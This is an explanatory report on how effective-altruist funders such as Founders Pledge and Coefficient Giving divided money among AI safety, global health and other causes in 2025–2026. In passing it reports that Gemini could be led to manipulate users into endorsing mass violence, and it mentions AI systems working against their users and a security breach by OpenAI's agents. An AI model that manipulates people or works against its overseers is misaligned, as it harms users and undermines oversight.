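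The suspension of US foreign aid changed Founders Pledge's plans more than any other event in 2025. Within weeks, Founders Pledge and another charity, The Life You Can Save, opened an emergency fund to keep health programs running. The fund raised more than $13 million in six months, according to Founders Pledge's *Improving global health and development*. Founders Pledge then started a longer-term fund for global health. It also hired outside AI, adding a senior health and development researcher in May 2025 who had spent six years at GiveWell.

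AI did become more important within the catastrophic-risk program. In 2025, seven of its main fund's ten grants, with about 59% of the money, had AI as a central subject. Several paid for unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI risks, and another added AI to a course for arms control negotiators. But the program's stated focus that year was competition between the United States, China and Russia, and its largest grant was the one on ending a nuclear war.

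In the first half of 2026 the program made five grants specifically for advanced AI, worth just over $1.1 million. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) explains that regulators had gained powers over AI companies before they had the means to use them. The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a research organization that is developing tests of manipulation for the EU's AI regulator. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused direct requests to do so. By comparison, the Climate Fund's first grants of 2026 came to about $20 million.

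The program's staff also changed. Sammy Martin, who has a background in AI risk research, joined in 2025, and Ruhl stopped co-leading the fund during 2026. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* now lists a team of three led by Matt Lerner, the head of research. The program has separate portfolios for great-power conflict and nuclear risk, AI, biosecurity, and experimental projects. If the team makes fewer nuclear grants in 2027, the change of staff may be as likely a reason as any new assessment of the risks.

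Founders Pledge's new chief executive, Charlotte Monico, promised in 2026 that it would stay committed to work on disease, climate change and catastrophic risk. Its members probably help keep its focus broad. They made their money in many industries, choose where their own donations go, and paid over 30% of the organization's operating costs in 2024. A research team that covered only AI would have little to offer many of them.

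### Who chooses the cause

EA Funds asks donors to choose between animal welfare, global health, AI safety and the movement's infrastructure. The managers of each fund then rank projects within its cause, but they don't help donors choose between causes.

Longview gives its largest clients some help choosing between causes, but only among catastrophic risks. Its service for people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI is for donors who already accept the case for doing so. A donor undecided between malaria and AI would find AI and nuclear specialists at Longview, but nobody who specializes in malaria.

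Founders Pledge comes closest to advising donors on how to choose between causes, because its researchers cover health, climate and catastrophic risk. Ben Medlock, a member who co-founded the keyboard company SwiftKey, says it has helped him think about the balance between different areas of need. Its published results are harder to compare. It estimated that grants from the emergency health fund would save 4,718 lives, but it describes its diplomatic grants by the conversations they started. Members have to judge for themselves how the value of a channel between Washington and Beijing compares with that of saving lives.

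Small donors who want someone else to divide their money among AI, pandemics and nuclear war have fewer choices than in 2025. Founders Pledge's catastrophic-risk fund is open to the public and still covers all three, but Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it.

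## Coefficient Giving: a funder that expanded AI and other causes together

Coefficient Giving gives away far more money than the donor advisers and pooled funds, several of which it has supported. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reported in September that the funder was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, about ten times what Founders Pledge directed in 2025. AI became a larger part of its giving, but global health, farm animals and biosecurity were also due to receive more money.

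### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews instead of ranking all its options on one scale. It calls this practice worldview diversification. A worldview is a set of debatable beliefs about whose welfare counts, what evidence to trust and how far ahead to look, and each worldview favours a different kind of giving.

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) illustrated the trouble with measuring different causes on a single scale by comparing bed nets with campaigns against cages for hens. GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100, while Open Philanthropy estimated that the campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life was 25% better for two years, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's would then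 think the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as much would still favor the campaigns by 100 to 1, but someone who thinks chickens don't suffer in a way that matters would not fund them at all.

Diminishing returns are one argument for spreading the money. Karnofsky guessed that, in causes like farm animals or AI, ten times the money might achieve only twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Spending everything on the best achieves 10 units, and splitting the money evenly achieves 14. On the same assumptions, concentrating the money achieves more if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

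Many people who put AI first believe the gap is much larger than that, as 80,000 Hours did when it scored causes in 2016. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of orders of magnitude would probably defeat the argument from diminishing returns, but he was too unsure of his reasoning to believe the gap was that large.

His other main argument is that people with different values, negotiating before they knew which of them would be rich, might well agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on the others' causes. This argument doesn't require comparing the worldviews. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, its current statement of the policy, relies most on the related idea that some values can't be measured on a common scale. It names four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and animals. Coefficient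 Giving divides money among them largely by how credible it finds each one, and accepts that this won't do the most good by any single standard.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy said that judging every grant by the same measure would probably put all its money behind one worldview, so it expected to divide its capital into separate buckets. This division makes it harder for one cause to take another's budget. An AI proposal competes mainly with other work on catastrophic risks, even if its supporters rate it far above bed nets. But the buckets can change size. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that the organization still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds".

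Comparisons within global health and wellbeing are much more exact. Coefficient Giving sets a minimum standard, or bar, for grants there. A bar of 2,000x means each dollar must do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how it checked this bar against GiveWell's. Researchers from both organizations assessed samples of each other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own roughly three times as high as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving gave both sides' views equal weight and raised its estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health. These changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better.

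For catastrophic risks, such as an attack with an engineered virus, Coefficient Giving (2025) relies more on qualitative comparisons and on ranking grants against each other, because nobody can directly measure a small fall in the chance of disaster.

### Spending from 2022 to 2026

Open Philanthropy recommended roughly $650 million in grants in 2022, and in October 2023 it promised $300 million over three years to GiveWell's recommendations. Comparable yearly totals for AI start in 2024.

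| Year | AI | Biosecurity | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | About $450 million | About $650 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | About $600 million | Over $1 billion |
| 2026 | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by September | Includes $1 billion committed to GiveWell's recommendations | About $2 billion expected |

The AI and biosecurity figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which describes the AI total as funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. The 2024 total is calculated from Berger's statement that giving rose by over 50% in 2025, and "everything else" is the total minus AI and biosecurity. Most of "everything else" in 2025 was spent on helping people and farm animals. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing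 Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reports over $400 million in grants for this work.

AI's share of the total rose from about a quarter in 2024 to a third in 2025. The 2026 share is harder to estimate because AI, biosecurity and GiveWell alone come to more than $2.1 billion, which exceeds the expected total of $2 billion. That total probably leaves out GiveWell money that Coefficient Giving has promised but not yet granted. By 30 November, it had funded only $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations that year. If its other global health and wellbeing grants came to between $300 million and $500 million, AI received around 40% of the money committed in 2026 and about half of the money granted.

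The rapid growth in AI giving seems to have surprised even Berger. In March 2026 he warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because his staff wanted to spend time creating organizations that could grow later. In August alone, they committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### The new name and funds for other donors

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, mainly to mark its growing work with donors other than Good Ventures. These donors gave over $100 million in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total. The team that works with them grew from two people to ten.

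When it took the new name, Coefficient Giving turned each of its program areas into a fund that other donors could join. It invites donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch, and designs separate sets of grants for people who would rather make their own decisions. It had already tried pooled funds outside AI. Twelve partners committed over $125 million to its Lead Exposure Action Fund, which aims to reduce lead poisoning, and the Abundance & Growth Fund started with $120 million.

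Separate funds make money harder to move between causes. A donor who chooses the farm animal fund has already decided which cause to support, a decision that worldview diversification is supposed to guide. Coefficient Giving will advise donors who ask how to divide their money, but it thinks giving to a single area can make sense for smaller donors and people with strong convictions. If outside donations keep growing, it will decide the balance between causes for a smaller share of the money it handles.

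### Larger and faster AI grants

Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for moving faster on AI. Its staff think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and they expect a large amount of new philanthropic money. Organizations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well, so a grant now is worth more to them than the same grant in two years.

The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates its founding to June 2026, a month before the announcement. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is guaranteed, while the other $52 million depends on successful hiring and how much computing power it needs. Resolution plans to use AI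 systems to speed up mathematical and experimental research on alignment. In all of 2025, Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety, across more than 200 grants.

Resolution received its money six weeks after the first conversation. It took 12 days to make a $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Moving this quickly makes sense if time is short, but it leaves fewer chances to catch a weak plan before a new organization has hired people.

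Established groups also received larger grants. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their users. Epoch, once a sponsored project at Rethink Priorities, is due to receive $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find people who could start new AI safety organizations. *About Project Tailwind* describes plans to use talent scouts, pay for successful referrals of founders, and hold pitch days and workshops. Coefficient Giving's separate appeal, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, explains that many useful projects don't exist because nobody promising has applied to run them. Its examples include policy work in neglected countries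 and software to protect AI companies' systems from theft and attack.

Coefficient Giving lost some of its AI researchers as its AI budget grew. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith left in 2025, and Davidson went on to co-found Forethought. Berger wrote that outside groups could do this kind of research well, but that turning a good paper into a funding plan still required in-house staff. He listed rebuilding the research team as a possible priority for 2026.

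### Billions for global health

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, a little over 10% of what it then expected to give that year. Seven months later, it raised the amount to $1 billion. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts GiveWell's total grants in 2025, from all donors, at $418 million.

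Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives the expected growth in philanthropy as the main reason for the increase. If other donors will soon fund the best remaining health projects, money spent now will save more lives per dollar than money spent later. Health charities also need time to grow. Good Ventures had long wanted to give faster, and GiveWell offered a way to do so without hiring many more grantmakers.

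AI was a secondary reason for spending more on malaria, although people usually cite the prospect of powerful AI as a reason to move money to AI. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures generally expect that the world could become so much richer if the transition to transformative AI goes well that poor countries would need less charity. On that view, a funder with a fixed amount for global health should spend it sooner.

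The plan's funding probably depends on AI too. Coefficient Giving says much of the future money it expects depends on "the valuations of some extremely volatile assets". It doesn't name them, but they probably include shares in AI companies. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If those share prices collapsed, both health charities and AI safety groups could be left with plans they can't fund. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says future funding is as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero.

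In August 2026 Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant to date, $212 million to the Against Malaria Foundation for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Coefficient Giving, 2026). GiveWell contributed another $64 million, and together the grants will pay for the distribution of about 90 million nets. GiveWell estimates that this will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths. Ten of the country's 26 provinces would otherwise have had no funding for their 2027–2029 campaigns.

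Coefficient Giving had called the 2026 increase "a one-off surge rather than a new steady state", but on 30 November it promised another $3.5 billion. Of this, $1.5 billion is for GiveWell's core work in 2027 and $2 billion is for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The reasons were largely the same as in July. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, and progress against it had stalled even though nets and medicines are cheap. GiveWell will make the malaria grants itself, partly through a new program with the Global Fund, the largest international funder of work on the disease.

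Global health may also gain from Coefficient Giving's investments in AI. Coefficient Giving sometimes invests in for-profit companies that do safety and biosecurity work it wants to support. In October 2026 it announced that it would normally donate any shares it receives to the Against Malaria Foundation immediately. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) says the aim is to keep Coefficient Giving's AI policy work credibly independent of the companies it funds. The gift will produce no cash for some time, and its value is uncertain. Coefficient Giving made the commitment more to resolve a conflict of interest than to express a view about malaria, and it says it may choose other recipients later.

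### Whether AI displaced other causes

Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 to 2026 contradict the claim that AI displaced other causes, if displacement means that those causes lost money. Biosecurity grants grew at least fivefold, and Coefficient Giving promised GiveWell's recommendations ten times as much for 2026 as the yearly average of its 2023 commitment. It says it is also significantly increasing its farm animal grants. Coefficient Giving has not pivoted to AI, although AI takes a larger share of its budget than before.

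The evidence of displacement is better for 2023. The bar for global health and wellbeing grants rose from about 1,000x to 2,100x that year, and Coefficient Giving lists "shifting allocations in our portfolio" among the reasons. A project that could save a year of healthy life for $75 would have met the bar in 2022, missed it from late 2023, and met it again after July 2026, when the bar returned to 1,000x. Falling assets and the discovery of better health projects also raised the bar, and Coefficient Giving doesn't say which cause areas gained from the shift. AI may have received some of the money, but these statements don't show how much.

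AI also didn't simply displace other causes in the organization's leadership. Karnofsky, who had decided to work only on AI, left in April 2024. AI spending doubled in 2025 under Berger, who had spent most of his time at the organization on global health and was at first sceptical about the AI work. He credits the steady progress of AI systems with changing his mind.

Staff time is scarcer than money at Coefficient Giving, and AI may be taking more of it. Global health can use a billion dollars with few extra staff because GiveWell does most of the research. AI grants need specialists who can judge new organizations and sometimes help create them. Coefficient Giving had at least ten openings in May 2026 for grantmakers and generalists working on catastrophic risks, according to the *EA Organisation Updates thread* (2026). It planned to hire about 70 people that year across all its work, so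 those openings don't show where most new staff would work.

The growth in global health money also did little for the kinds of research groups and advisers that turned to AI, because most of it pays for nets, vaccines and other health programs. A research group could lose its health or animal team for lack of support even while its largest funder spent more than ever on both causes. Coefficient Giving's spending totals therefore don't show whether AI displaced other work inside the organizations it funds, such as Rethink Priorities, whose AI institute it supported with separate grants.

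### The cause prioritization team

Coefficient Giving's cause prioritization team is part of its global health and wellbeing division, though the team's name may suggest that it compares AI with all other causes. *Research Fellow and Strategy Fellow on the Cause Prioritization Team*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, lists the team's main tasks as recommending new funds and dividing money among that division's programs. Coefficient Giving planned to hire at least three people.

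Staff pages list Deena Mousa, Peter Hickman, Philipp Kastrau and Felipe Doria as team members, so the team had at least four people besides the new hires. Hickman and Kastrau have doctorates in economics, Mousa was a management consultant, and Doria joined in March 2026 while studying for a doctorate in philosophy.

*Coefficient Giving is hiring Research Fellows and Strategy Fellows* (Hinthorn, 2026) describes three sub-teams. One looks for new programs that could each spend more than $100 million. Another makes exploratory grants in areas that might become programs, and the third evaluates Coefficient Giving's own work. The exploratory grants have covered education in poorer countries, eye care, migration, and uses of AI to improve health and incomes.

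The team's most visible output is the programs its research led to, including those on air quality, economic growth, global aid policy and lead poisoning. Lead poisoning, for example, contributes to around a million deaths a year, similar to malaria or tuberculosis, but philanthropists had been spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it. Evidence also suggested that governments could reduce exposure cheaply. After Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

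Most of this research compares problems within global health and wellbeing. The job description gives the team no role in deciding whether the next $100 million should go to lead exposure or AI safety. Senior leaders and Good Ventures presumably make that choice based on how credible they find each worldview.

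## Did dependence on a few funders drive the shift?

No published record shows Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) telling an organization to drop its other causes for AI. But a funder that supplies half of an organization's income can influence its plans without giving orders, and few of the groups that turned to AI had another funder of similar size. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* counts $1.25 billion in grants from six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism in 2025. Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion that year, so it probably accounts for about four-fifths of the total. Most of that money came from one couple. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* describes the lead-exposure fund launched in 2024 as the organization's first major attempt to work with funders other than Good Ventures.

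### Income from the largest funder

Effective Ventures, a British charity, was the legal home of 80,000 Hours and Forethought until early 2025, and also housed EA Funds and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) lists the loss of a major donor among the charity's main risks and says that Open Philanthropy supplied most of its funding. The trustees expected "ample warning" of any cut, which the charity would have needed because it had only £62,563 in free reserves in June 2025. It held millions more, but donors had restricted most of that to particular purposes, and much of the rest was tied up in a country house it was trying to sell.

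80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that the organization had received about £45 million by January 2026, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is at least 44% of the total, and probably well over half, because no other donor had given more than £2 million. 80,000 Hours had put its total at £30.9 million in May 2024, so about £14 million arrived over the next 20 months. Open Philanthropy lists a $6.6 million grant for general support in October 2024 and a $2.7 million grant for marketing, which Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)* dates to February 2025. Together, these grants were worth about £7 million, or half of the new money, not counting anything the funder gave later.

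The share is much harder to work out for Rethink Priorities. Grantable's *Rethink Priorities*, which draws on US tax filings, finds $42.5 million in grants to the organization from 2020 to 2024. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund gave $7.1 million of this, or 17%. Another $21 million came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds accounts for donors and makes grants on their advice. The filings don't name these donors. If all of that money came from Tuna and Moskovitz, their share would be about 66%. The total also includes money for sponsored groups, so it is weak evidence of who paid for the core research teams.

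| Organization | Period | Largest known funder | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | All years to January 2026 | Coefficient Giving | At least 44%, probably well over half |
| Effective Ventures (UK) | Year to June 2025 | Open Philanthropy | More than half |
| Rethink Priorities | 2020–2024 | Tuna and Moskovitz | Roughly 17% to 66% of recorded US grants |
| Legal Priorities Project | To July 2022 | FTX Future Fund | About 75% of listed grants |
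| Forethought | At launch | Two unnamed donors | Unpublished |

Longview doesn't publish a comparable share either, but Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records a $15.2 million grant for Longview's operating costs. The largest funder in the field therefore helps pay for the free advice Longview gives other wealthy people about where to donate.

Founders Pledge kept a broad range of causes and draws on many more donors. Founders Pledge (2024) reports that its community guided more than $238 million to charity that year and gained 130 new members. This fits the idea that dependence on one funder narrows an organization, but Effective Ventures is a counterexample. Its projects shared a majority funder, Open Philanthropy, yet only 80,000 Hours and Forethought chose AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism still favoured no single cause, and EA Funds kept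 raising money for animals and global health. Effective Ventures published Open Philanthropy's share of funding only for all its projects together, so some may have depended on it more than others.

### Influence without orders

A funder can steer an organization most directly by restricting what a grant can be spent on. A group that receives money only for AI will hire for AI, whatever its leaders' priorities. Evidence that this caused a pivot would be grant terms that limited the money to AI, followed by cuts to programs without earmarked funding.

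Rethink Priorities' finances partly support the idea that funders drove the shift. Donors restricted 92% of the contributions it recorded for 2024 ($16.5 million of $18.0 million), and Open Philanthropy made separate grants to IAPS. But Open Philanthropy also gave Rethink Priorities a general grant that year covering its animal, health, worldview and survey teams, which suggests it did not want only AI work. Restrictions explain even less at 80,000 Hours, because its largest recent grants were for general support.

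However, those grants came from a budget for global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy lists even its 2023 grants to 80,000 Hours under that heading, though 80,000 Hours still published advice on many other problems at the time. Its staff presumably knew which part of their work the funder valued most. An organization in that position may start planning around what it expects the funder to renew, even if the funder attaches no conditions.

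Evidence of this kind of anticipation would include internal documents in which staff judged plans by their chance of funding, or a list of projects that staff never proposed. Nobody has published either for the shift to AI. The clearest example is Rethink Priorities' decision not to use unrestricted money for work on shrimp and insects in 2026, which it made partly because of the preferences of several key donors. Donors' preferences can presumably shape decisions about AI too.

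An organization with other sources of money can survive a wrong guess. In a forum discussion, *Funding diversification for mid-large EA organizations*, one participant urged groups to seek donors outside the movement, partly because it would teach them to explain their work to people who don't share their assumptions. Another agreed that this was valuable but hard.

Hiring can also follow grants, and the evidence for this would be a dated grant followed by new jobs in the same field. Rethink Priorities told donors it could use up to $12.9 million in 2022 but spent about $7.5 million, so its growth depended heavily on which requests donors met. It credited EA Funds and Open Philanthropy with trusting it to open whole departments, including AI governance. Such funders often covered only 25% to 50% of an area's needs, which limited their control but still let them decide where growth could begin.

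Health teams grew this way too. Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Research Assistant and Expenses* records $120,000 from Open Philanthropy in July 2022 for a hire under its global health and wellbeing program. The effect is probably larger at Longview, which went from two AI grantmakers to six in the year after its $15.2 million grant. Those six specialists are well placed to find more AI work.

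Deference to the funder's judgement is the hardest influence to separate from honest persuasion. Open Philanthropy had a team investigating the beliefs behind its choice of causes, with a special focus on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who joined the team full-time in 2019 and later led it, recalls a summary of the hypotheses it studied as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team's work included Ajeya Cotra's well-known report on AI timelines. A career adviser who found that report convincing was persuaded by its arguments, while one who reasoned that such a large and careful funder must be right was deferring to it. One sign of deference would be groups changing course soon after the funder did, without citing any new evidence about AI.

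Deference to grantmakers could do harm even if only a few of them were wrong. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. They also recruit founders and design projects, so their opinions affect which organizations exist.

### Months of funding at Rethink Priorities

Restricted giving can weaken research across causes even if no donor intends it. Rethink Priorities' November 2025 funding table shows that its Worldview Investigations department held $445,000 on 30 September and had estimated spending of $825,000 for the year. At that rate, the department could keep going for about 6.5 months without new income.

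| Department | Funds held | Estimated 2025 spending | Months of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | $1,265,000 | $1,035,000 | 14.7 |
| Animal welfare | $1,405,000 | $1,595,000 | 10.6 |
| Surveys and data analysis | $220,000 | $355,000 | 7.4 |
| AI Strategy (new in 2025) | $15,000 | $25,000 | 7.2 |
| Worldview Investigations | $445,000 | $825,000 | 6.5 |

Rethink Priorities aims for at least 12 months of reserves in every area, but only global health had that much. Apart from the new AI Strategy team, whose budget was still tiny, the two teams that belong to no single cause had the thinnest reserves. This would make sense if most donors pick a cause first, then look for work to fund within it. A donor who cares about chickens can fund the animal team, and one who cares about malaria can fund the health team, but few donors would choose research on how to compare the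 two first.

Unrestricted money could fill the gap, but Rethink Priorities said its main institutional funders typically didn't provide any. The shortage affects even small tasks, such as writing up finished research for the public. In an earlier appeal, Rethink Priorities said this work used unrestricted funds and took time away from paid commissions. It asked donors for $1,000 to $10,000 per piece to clear the backlog.

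Another $380,000 would have given Worldview Investigations a full year of funding, so one medium-sized grant could have changed the ranking. The table also leaves out future commissions, which matter a great deal to the health and survey teams. Balances on a single day can be unrepresentative, but Worldview Investigations was in much the same position nine months earlier, when it held $404,800, just under six months of spending at the 2025 rate.

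IAPS doesn't fit this argument well. At the end of 2024, Rethink Priorities held about $1.5 million for AI governance, enough for about seven months at its 2023 rate of spending on AI. Funders supposedly wanted AI work most, yet the reserve for it was nearly as thin. A low balance may only mean that the next grant hasn't arrived.

Open Philanthropy also helped to fund the team whose reserve would last longest. In 2025 it commissioned more health research from Rethink Priorities and promised to match up to $400,000 in unrestricted donations to the health team through 2027. This support is hard to reconcile with the idea that one funder pushed the whole organization towards AI. It doesn't prove that the people who fund catastrophic-risk work were indifferent to what Rethink Priorities did, because Open Philanthropy divides its money between separate budgets.

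### Other explanations

Staff at several of these organizations say they changed their minds because of progress in AI. The Legal Priorities Project listed shorter AI timelines among its reasons for the shift in 2023, as did 80,000 Hours in 2025. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* also starts from the speed of AI progress, but it argues for a wider agenda that includes AI welfare and the concentration of power. This explanation fits the rapid, visible improvement in AI systems, and it accounts for why groups with different funders moved in the same direction. But an organization's expected date for AGI doesn't settle its strategy. 80,000 Hours pushed back its date in January 2026 and kept its focus on AI.

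Demand from governments best explains the policy groups' shift to AI. After ChatGPT's release, officials wanted advice on export controls, safety tests and liability, and IAPS and LawAI could supply it. This demand probably mattered less to 80,000 Hours, although new jobs in AI policy gave it more vacancies to help fill.

Opinion within the movement had also shifted before most of these decisions. By late 2022, AI risk had caught up with global poverty in Rethink Priorities' survey of the movement's priorities, so leaders who turned to AI after that shared the priority with many of their supporters. But Open Philanthropy had some influence over opinion too, because it paid for much of the work and advertising of 80,000 Hours, which had helped draw in many of the movement's members. The survey therefore can't establish that opinion shifted independently of the funder.

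The movement's name became a problem at about the same time. Many people stopped calling themselves effective altruists after the FTX scandal, and in April 2024 Open Philanthropy paid Rethink Priorities $88,240 to test public responses to different branding strategies, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities — Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research*. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identify only as people working on AI safety. It attributes this change to their desire to build organizations and political alliances too large for a niche ideology.

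A damaged name doesn't explain why organizations dropped global health, though it does give them a reason to drop the label. An embarrassed organization could have rebranded itself as a charity for the world's poor, which would have been much less controversial. The political attacks of 2026 came too late to explain the decisions of 2023 to 2025, and they would have given organizations a reason to move away from AI risk. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that officials objected mainly to the movement's warnings about AI.

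### Which came first, the grant or the decision?

| Organization | Decision or change | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS | AI team at work in 2022, new name in autumn 2023 | Its own Open Philanthropy grants in early 2024 |
| Legal Priorities Project | New direction published in May 2023 | FTX, its main known funder, collapsed in November 2022 |
| 80,000 Hours | Under discussion by early 2024, announced in March 2025 | General support in May 2023, October 2023 and October 2024, and a marketing grant in February 2025 |
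| Forethought | New group started in mid-2024 | Two private donors at launch, Coefficient Giving's endorsement by November 2025 |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI grantmakers rose from two to six during 2025 | Grants for operating costs in December 2023 and October 2024 |

80,000 Hours received money from Open Philanthropy both before and during its internal discussion about narrowing its focus to AI. The earlier grants were for general support when the organization covered many causes, so they don't look like a reward for narrowing. The October 2024 grant is more ambiguous, because staff had been discussing the change for months by then and outsiders don't know what they told Open Philanthropy.

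IAPS was named before it received its own grants, although earlier funding had helped to create the team. Open Philanthropy was also expanding that autumn. *New roles on my team* mentions more than 20 openings across its teams working on catastrophic risks, and ChatGPT may well have prompted both organizations to grow. Those who turned to AI could not always count on funding, either. Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a staff shortage had held back its grants for technical AI safety for a year or two, and that it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund (Favaloro).

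The strongest version of the funding theory, that groups turned to AI because their main funder required it, therefore looks wrong. Leaders mostly seem to have chosen AI for their own reasons, and funding then affected how quickly they could act and which of their other programs could continue. Rethink Priorities is some evidence against such a requirement, since it stayed broad and still received grants for several causes. A group that turned to AI against its funder's wishes, or lost a grant for refusing to make the shift, would be better evidence, but there is no clear public example of either.

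### Money from AI companies

These organizations may soon depend less on one couple and more on money from the AI industry. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026) values at $112 billion in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation.

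Anthropic's employees may matter as much to small research groups as its founders do. The company has about 5,300 employees, and Olson's *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026) reports that roughly half take part in its donation matching. Early staff could have their gifts matched three to one. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favours causes such as AI safety and global health.

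This money can't have caused the earlier pivots directly, since many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Expecting the money can still affect current plans, as it did when Coefficient Giving increased its global health budget. Pollard quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who finds that few technology executives have "managed to empty the safe". A pledge of $112 billion could therefore lead to much less in donations, or to donations spread over decades.

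The value of the pledges also depends on Anthropic's share price. If the company lost half its value before the founders gave any money away, their $112 billion would become $56 billion. Effective altruists had a similar experience with FTX, and *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) notes that the movement was still recovering from it. The comparison is limited because Anthropic has real products and large revenues. But a charity that hires 50 people because it expects money from a donor's shares faces much the same problem whether fraud or an ordinary market fall makes those shares worthless.

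A fall in AI shares would hurt some causes more than others. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, safety groups might need less money, but malaria would kill as many people as before. Safety groups would be in more trouble if a strict new law made AI companies safer but less valuable, because the groups' own success could reduce their income. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, makes a related point about Redwood Research, which is funded by Coefficient Giving and helped investigate a security breach by OpenAI's agents. If AI wealth pays for more work of this kind, the budget for scrutinizing AI companies will depend on how highly investors value them.

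Having thousands of donors should still make organizations less dependent on pleasing a single funder. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one source, and he expected mid-sized donors to play an outsized role. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving also doesn't expect his organization to be overwhelmingly dominant. People with an unusual project that one grantmaker rejects would have more donors to ask. But most of those donors would own the same shares, so they might all have to cut back in the same month.

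### Conflicts of interest

Critics think the AI industry's money will make the movement less willing to oppose the industry. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement's ties to the companies are now too strong, and that it is too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. Shultz (2026) objects in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* to the influence that newly rich employees will have. The philosopher Alice Crary makes a broader criticism in *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy* (2026). She compares some philanthropy to gas companies' advertisements about their work with conservationists, and warns that even sincere attempts to do good can go wrong.

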